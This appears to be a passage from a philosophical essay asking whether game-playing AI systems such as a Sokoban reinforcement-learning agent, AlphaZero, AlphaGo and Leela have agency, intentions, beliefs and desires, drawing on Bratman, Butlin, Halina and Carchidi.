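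The Sokoban agent clearly meets Butlin's conditions, since it learned to make pushes that help only later. AlphaZero is harder to classify. Its policy learns by imitating the search, and the search plans with rules that programmers supplied. Butlin holds that neither imitation nor planning with a supplied model is enough for agency. But in self-play, AlphaZero's moves determine which positions it meets next, and the search selects moves by their consequences, using values learned from game results. So AlphaZero as a whole seems to qualify. Maia does not, because it learned only to copy human moves. A Leela network that learned from another network's stored games is a doubtful case for the same reason.

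Like historical theories of representation, this view implies that two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they are agents, depending on how they got those weights. Butlin accepts this kind of result, and thinks an exact replica of an adult human that appeared by chance would not be an agent at first. The name "agent" does not help decide the matter. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that researchers were already using the term in 1995, before they knew anything about what modern networks learn.

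### The Sokoban agent's plans as intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is the usual starting point for theories of intention. Someone who intends to fly to Tokyo tomorrow does more than want to go. They have stopped deciding whether to go and started thinking about how to get to the airport. They turn down invitations for tomorrow evening, and they won't reconsider the trip without some reason. An intention in this sense involves commitment and stability, and it controls what the person does.

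The plans in the Sokoban agent's memory control its later actions. When researchers edited the route for a box, the agent often followed the new one, although this worked much less reliably in hard levels. The agent also derives means from ends in a simple way, by working out where it must stand to make a planned push.

The evidence for stability is mixed. The agent replans when a wall blocks its route, but it sometimes keeps to a longer route after a shorter one opens. People with intentions behave similarly, because reconsidering every plan at every step would waste effort. But the agent may keep to the old route only because activation for that route is already strong. It also sometimes changes its plan after small differences that should not matter. Researchers could test for commitment by opening new routes that save one step or ten, at various times after the agent forms its plan. A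 committed agent should ignore small improvements, especially later on, but take large ones.

Commitment is the least certain of the three. In the agent's memory, competing directions suppress each other until one is left, which resembles the end of deliberation. However, nobody has shown that the agent treats a plan it has settled on differently from one that is merely ahead. Bush and colleagues suspect that it treats some routes as finished, and evidence for this would strengthen the comparison.

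*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, disputes Bratman's idea that people first settle on an end and then plan the means. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. Since the value of an end depends on what it takes to reach it, an agent that plans this way chooses ends and means together. AlphaZero's search fits this definition well, but the Sokoban agent fits it less clearly, because researchers have found only part of a model of how its actions change the board.

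On Bratman's account, an intention commits an agent to a plan and guides its later choices. AlphaZero's network carries no activations from one move to the next, so it has to work out any plan again from each new position. It may appear to follow a long plan because it keeps rating the same moves best. If another plan became slightly better halfway through, nothing in the network would hold it to the original. Leela's representation of a rook move two turns ahead is therefore better described as part of a calculation than as an intention.

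### Can a hand-written search be thinking?

In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher of science Marta Halina judges AlphaGo by standards from the study of animal minds. Psychologists credit an animal with insight if it solves a new problem without trial and error. In one experiment, food hung from a perch on a string too long to pull up in one go. A raven pecked at the string a few times, then pulled up a length, stepped on it and reached down for more, repeating this without a mistake until it got the food. Researchers who call this insight think the bird imagined the steps first.

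This kind of insight seems to require mental scenario building, which means trying out actions in the mind before doing them. It also seems to require an understanding of general properties, such as rigidity or weight, that the animal can apply beyond the situation in which it learned about them.

Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search is a form of mental scenario building. The program can follow the consequences of a possible move and reject it before playing. The search also explores moves the policy does not recommend, so it is not limited to what worked in training. But AlphaGo lacks general understanding. It learned Go on a 19×19 board under one set of rules and cannot adapt to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points for occupying all four corners. People usually pick up such variants easily. Halina extends this conclusion to AlphaZero, which can learn several games but cannot apply what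 it learned in one to another.

AlphaGo's search may count as its own thinking even though programmers wrote it. People did not design their own brains either, and they do their own thinking with methods they learned at school, such as long division. The programmers also did not know which moves the search would find. Those moves depend heavily on the network, which suggests moves and evaluates the positions they lead to.

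A person doing long division can notice that the method is not working, use a shortcut or stop, but AlphaGo's network cannot change the search procedure and does not represent that a search is taking place. So the search is part of how the engine thinks, if it thinks at all, but it is not something the network does.

On other accounts of agency, it matters less who wrote the search. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. AlphaZero's engine does this using the rules of the game. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems that search ahead with a model can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. MuZero is the clearest example among DeepMind's programs, because it learned its model as well as its values. In AlphaZero,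 the reason for a move would be partly learned (this position is good) and partly supplied (this move leads to it).

### The case against a humanlike AlphaGo

When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, many commentators described it in human terms. In *Do submarines swim?*, Carchidi (2022) blames this on a poor understanding of human intelligence. Following Noam Chomsky, Carchidi thinks people apply a double standard, which Chomsky calls methodological dualism. They accept that the immune system develops from a rich biological endowment, but expect the mind to be mostly a product of learning. Because they underestimate what the human mind contains, they easily see a similar mind in a machine.

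Carchidi argues that ordinary language use shows what AlphaGo lacks. People can produce any number of new sentences that suit the situation without being caused by it. For example, someone standing among elephants can talk about a poem set in New York. AlphaGo's moves also suit the situation, and it could go on making them indefinitely, but it responds only to the position on a particular kind of board, whereas a person could scratch a grid in the dirt and play Go with pebbles. Carchidi therefore denies that AlphaGo engages in "strategizing", and follows Chomsky in comparing debates about whether it learns or thinks to debates about whether submarines swim.

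This is a good argument against treating AlphaGo as humanlike, but it does not show that AlphaGo has no beliefs or plans. Crows also lack human language, yet many researchers explain their behaviour by what the crows know and expect. If the comparison with submarines is right, and it is only a matter of words whether AlphaGo strategises, then we learn no more about the program by denying that it does than by asserting it.

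Carchidi also cites Gary Marcus's list of the components that programmers built into AlphaGo Zero. But Chomskyans hold that built-in structure makes human intelligence possible, so having such structure cannot by itself count against a program. The relevant issue is how narrow the structure is. Carchidi also recommends studying the internal systems that produce behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Researchers did this in the experiments on Leela and the Sokoban agent, which provide more specific reasons for using words such as "plan" than a surprising move in a televised match could.

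### A world of sixty-four squares

Perhaps a system that has only encountered chess positions cannot have beliefs about anything. Halina says that for AlphaGo, anything beyond its standard game of Go "does not exist, so to speak". Donald Davidson, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, held that we can interpret a belief only as part of a whole pattern of beliefs. A person who believes that their queen is in danger also has beliefs that AlphaZero lacks, such as that chess is a game, that the opponent wants to win and that the carved piece will stay where it is.

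Narrowness would be a serious problem for a network that seemed to have beliefs about pandas, but it matters less for chess. Pandas are animals with bodies and ancestors, and a network that has seen only photographs of them might be tracking black-and-white patches. The rules of chess, by contrast, define almost everything about what a queen is. Even the physical piece is optional, since people can play by post or in their heads. A network that represented how the queen moves, what it can capture and how much its loss matters would have most of what there is to know about queens. The network's concepts are also connected in many ways, since attacks, defences, king safety and material all affect which move is best.

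Someone might object that the numbers in AlphaZero's network could describe something other than chess. If a factory scheduling problem had exactly the same structure as chess, the network could solve it without any change. One reason to say that its states are about chess is that it learned from games of chess. But those games were calculations in a computer, with no wooden pieces or human players. The states may be about the game's abstract structure, which the factory problem would share and which a system can still be right or wrong about.

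The more serious gaps concern desire. For people, pride, friendship, money and the wish to spend an evening well affect how much a win at chess matters and when to stop playing. AlphaZero's training scores a win as 1 and connects it with nothing else. Jebari and Lundborg see no fundamental difference between desires about a model and desires about the real world, because both guide action in the same way. That is plausible for choosing a move, but people can also give up a desire because something else matters more, and AlphaZero has nothing to weigh against winning.
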